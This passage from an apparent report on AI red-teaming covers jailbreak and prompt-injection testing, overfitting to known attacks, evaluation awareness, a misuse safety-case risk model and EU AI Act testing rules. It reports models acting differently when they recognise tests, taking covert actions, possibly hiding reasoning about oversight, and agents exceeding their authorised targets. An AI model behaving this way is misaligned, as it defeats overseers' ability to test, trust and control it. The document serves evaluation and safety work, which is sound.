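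However, human testers' failure to find anything may mean less than it used to. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that in the company's first contest, in 2024, clever contestants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill, and fewer people are now both able and willing to do it, so a contest that finds little could reflect either a stronger model or a shortage of skilled contestants.

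Nasr and colleagues suggest that in a small team, the people who built the defence should spend some time trying to break it by hand, which is cheaper than running a contest. The builders know the defence's details, which is the advantage a tester most wants an attacker to have.

### Training on the test's attacks

A model can also pass because it has learnt to recognise the test's attacks. One reason OpenAI gives for building GPT-Red is that collections of attacks are limited in size and models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. MetaSecAlign's rise from 2% to 96% is what a tester would expect if training had taught a model little more than those patterns.

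Training can work better when the attacker keeps searching for new weaknesses as the model learns. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, only this kind of training produced meaningful resistance, and only against the kinds of attack it included. GPT-Red applies this approach to language models on a large scale. Testing the model afterwards with the same attacker still favors the model, because it was trained against that attacker.

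The tests of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 show a partial solution. Half of the stored jailbreak prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. A separate test used adaptive, multi-turn attackers that were also absent from training and quite different from the ones used in it. For each attack budget, the model passed only if it never gave unsafe help in any attempt. It improved on earlier models in both tests, which is better evidence than a high score against familiar attacks.

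Comparisons with the earlier models can mislead, though, because OpenAI's attackers had produced the stored prompts by trying to jailbreak those models. Prompts chosen because they worked on one model will make almost any other model look safer, even if the two are equally secure.

OpenAI also reports that resistance to indirect injection, averaged over queries, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures therefore became about 18 times rarer. But the test favored the model, because it used GPT-Red's attacks and the training followed the same approach.

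A pass also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was initially easier to jailbreak in some respects. The company responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the model refuses, according to system card points reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Models that notice the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they usually look for it in the model's written reasoning. The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026), as Mowshowitz reproduces it, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found such awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning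 effort.

A model's awareness that it is being tested doesn't prove that the result is wrong. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5, a 2025 model, reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and specifically recognised a test of its alignment in 14%. It took fewer covert actions in samples where it mentioned such a test. Apollo Research attributes this pattern to differences between the test environments rather than to the awareness itself. Some environments could have been both easier to recognise and less likely to provoke covert actions. Apollo Research still couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaved better in tests than it would in use.

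A model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record of whether it recognized a test. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and warns that a model may stop writing such reasoning down as training continues. A decline in written signs of test awareness could therefore mean that the model recognizes tests less often or only that it mentions them less often.

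A model's ability to recognise a test is probably less of a problem for jailbreak tests than for tests of what an agent does unprompted. A real jailbreak also looks like an attack, so a model that becomes cautious when it sees one will also be cautious in use. OpenAI reports that in a test of whether agents take forbidden shortcuts on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. But a model could get a perfect score by recognising the test, and still be unreliable elsewhere. OpenAI later added to its system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

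Awareness can also bias a result in the other direction. A model that treats a mailbox as fake might follow an injected instruction on the basis that it harms no one. Building scenarios from real documents and realistic tool outputs reduces both biases. The team could also run a sample of its attacks in two versions, one obviously artificial and one closely modelled on its customers' mailboxes, and compare the rates.

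### From attacker effort to estimated risk

A developer that wants to base a release on test results has to connect those results to harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example is a hypothetical assistant that could help a novice, someone with little expertise and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm.

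The argument runs from effort to risk in five steps.

1. Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need answered.
2. Paid testers try to get the answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Graders score each response from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but each ban they would have received adds to their recorded time. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.
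4. Experts estimate how many people try to cause this harm each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both with no assistant and with an unprotected one.
5. The developer combines these figures to estimate how much harm the protected assistant would add.

The link between steps 2 and 4 is that safeguards cost the attacker time. Suppose a novice would make *Q* requests a week to an unprotected assistant, and getting *r* answers past the safeguards takes an extra *E*(*r*) weeks. Then

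*p*<sub>protected</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unprotected</sub>(*r*/*Q*),

where *p* is the chance of success after the time in brackets. The novice makes the same progress but takes longer, and some people give up first. If *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that people are willing to spend, the yearly risk is

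*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The added risk is *R* with the protected assistant minus *R* with no assistant. (The printed formula for the case with no assistant contains the unprotected assistant's success curve, which must be a slip.)

In a hypothetical example, a novice makes ten requests a week and spends an extra week jailbreaking the protected assistant for every ten answers. The novice then achieves as much in twelve weeks with the protected assistant as in six with the unprotected one.

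| Time spent | Share of attempts | Success, no assistant | Success, unprotected | Success, protected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 weeks | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.5% | 4% | 1% |
| 24 weeks | 10% | 2% | 10% | 4% |
| Average | | 0.41% | 2.8% | 0.82% |

With 50 attempts a year and $10 million of damage per success, the expected annual damage is about $2 million with no assistant, $14 million with an unprotected one and $4.1 million with a protected one. The protected assistant adds about $2 million a year, while the unprotected one adds about $12 million. If the developer's limit on added damage is $3 million a year, it can release the protected assistant.

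The conclusion depends heavily on the experts' figures. If they had expected 100 attempts a year instead of 50, the added risk would be about $4 million and the developer would have to hold the release, even with the same test results. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that it is still more useful than no model. That seems fair as long as the developer publishes the inputs and shows how the answer changes with them.

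The estimate also has to stay current. If someone publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, *E*(*r*) falls almost to zero and the added risk climbs towards $12 million after a delay, because each attempt takes weeks. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk took three months to cross the limit, so a developer that could respond within one month would have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The three-month figure depends on their example settings, and the argument doesn't work for harms that take only a few requests or a few days.

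A passed test can't by itself establish several of the supporting claims. The requests must represent what attackers would ask, the testers must be more capable on average than the novices, and the model must behave in the test as it does in use. The last claim is harder to defend now that models often recognise tests.

The team's log would add little to this kind of case because it counts attempts by software, while the calculation is based on the hours a person spends. To adapt the method, the team could pay a few capable people to attempt the same 200 goals against the complete assistant and record how long each success took.

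### What the law asks for

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by running and documenting adversarial tests. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, so the model in the example would fall well below that threshold.

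The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists red-teaming among the accepted evaluation methods. Developers that sign the code agree to test whether their safeguards work as planned and whether people could get around them, for example with jailbreaks. They also agree to give evaluators enough time, access and computing power and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent outside evaluators. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum attack success rate. Developers define the level of risk they will accept and must justify it.

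### A threshold that the test can't settle

Suppose the team will release the assistant only if attacks succeed on fewer than 5% of goals. The judge flagged 8 of 200, or 4%, which is below the threshold, but the 95% interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%. The data are therefore consistent with a true rate on either side of the threshold, such as 3% or 7%.

The assistant passes if the rule requires only the measured rate to be below 5%, but not if the whole interval must be. Before the test, the team should have written down which rule applies. The stricter rule makes more sense when a wrong release would do serious harm, because it leaves the burden of proof with the people who want to release the assistant.

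Under the stricter rule, a test with 200 goals passes only if the judge flags 3 or fewer. If the judge flags 17 or more, the whole interval is above 5%. Any number from 4 to 16 is inconclusive. If the measured rate stayed at 4%, the team would need roughly 1,800 goals to bring the top of the interval below 5%.

Before writing another 1,600 goals, the team should read the 12 flagged responses, which would take less than an hour. If every flag is a mistake, the measured rate on these goals falls to zero, though the judge may have missed some successes. If one of the responses contains a working method for serious harm, the team has a reason to delay the release whatever the rate is.
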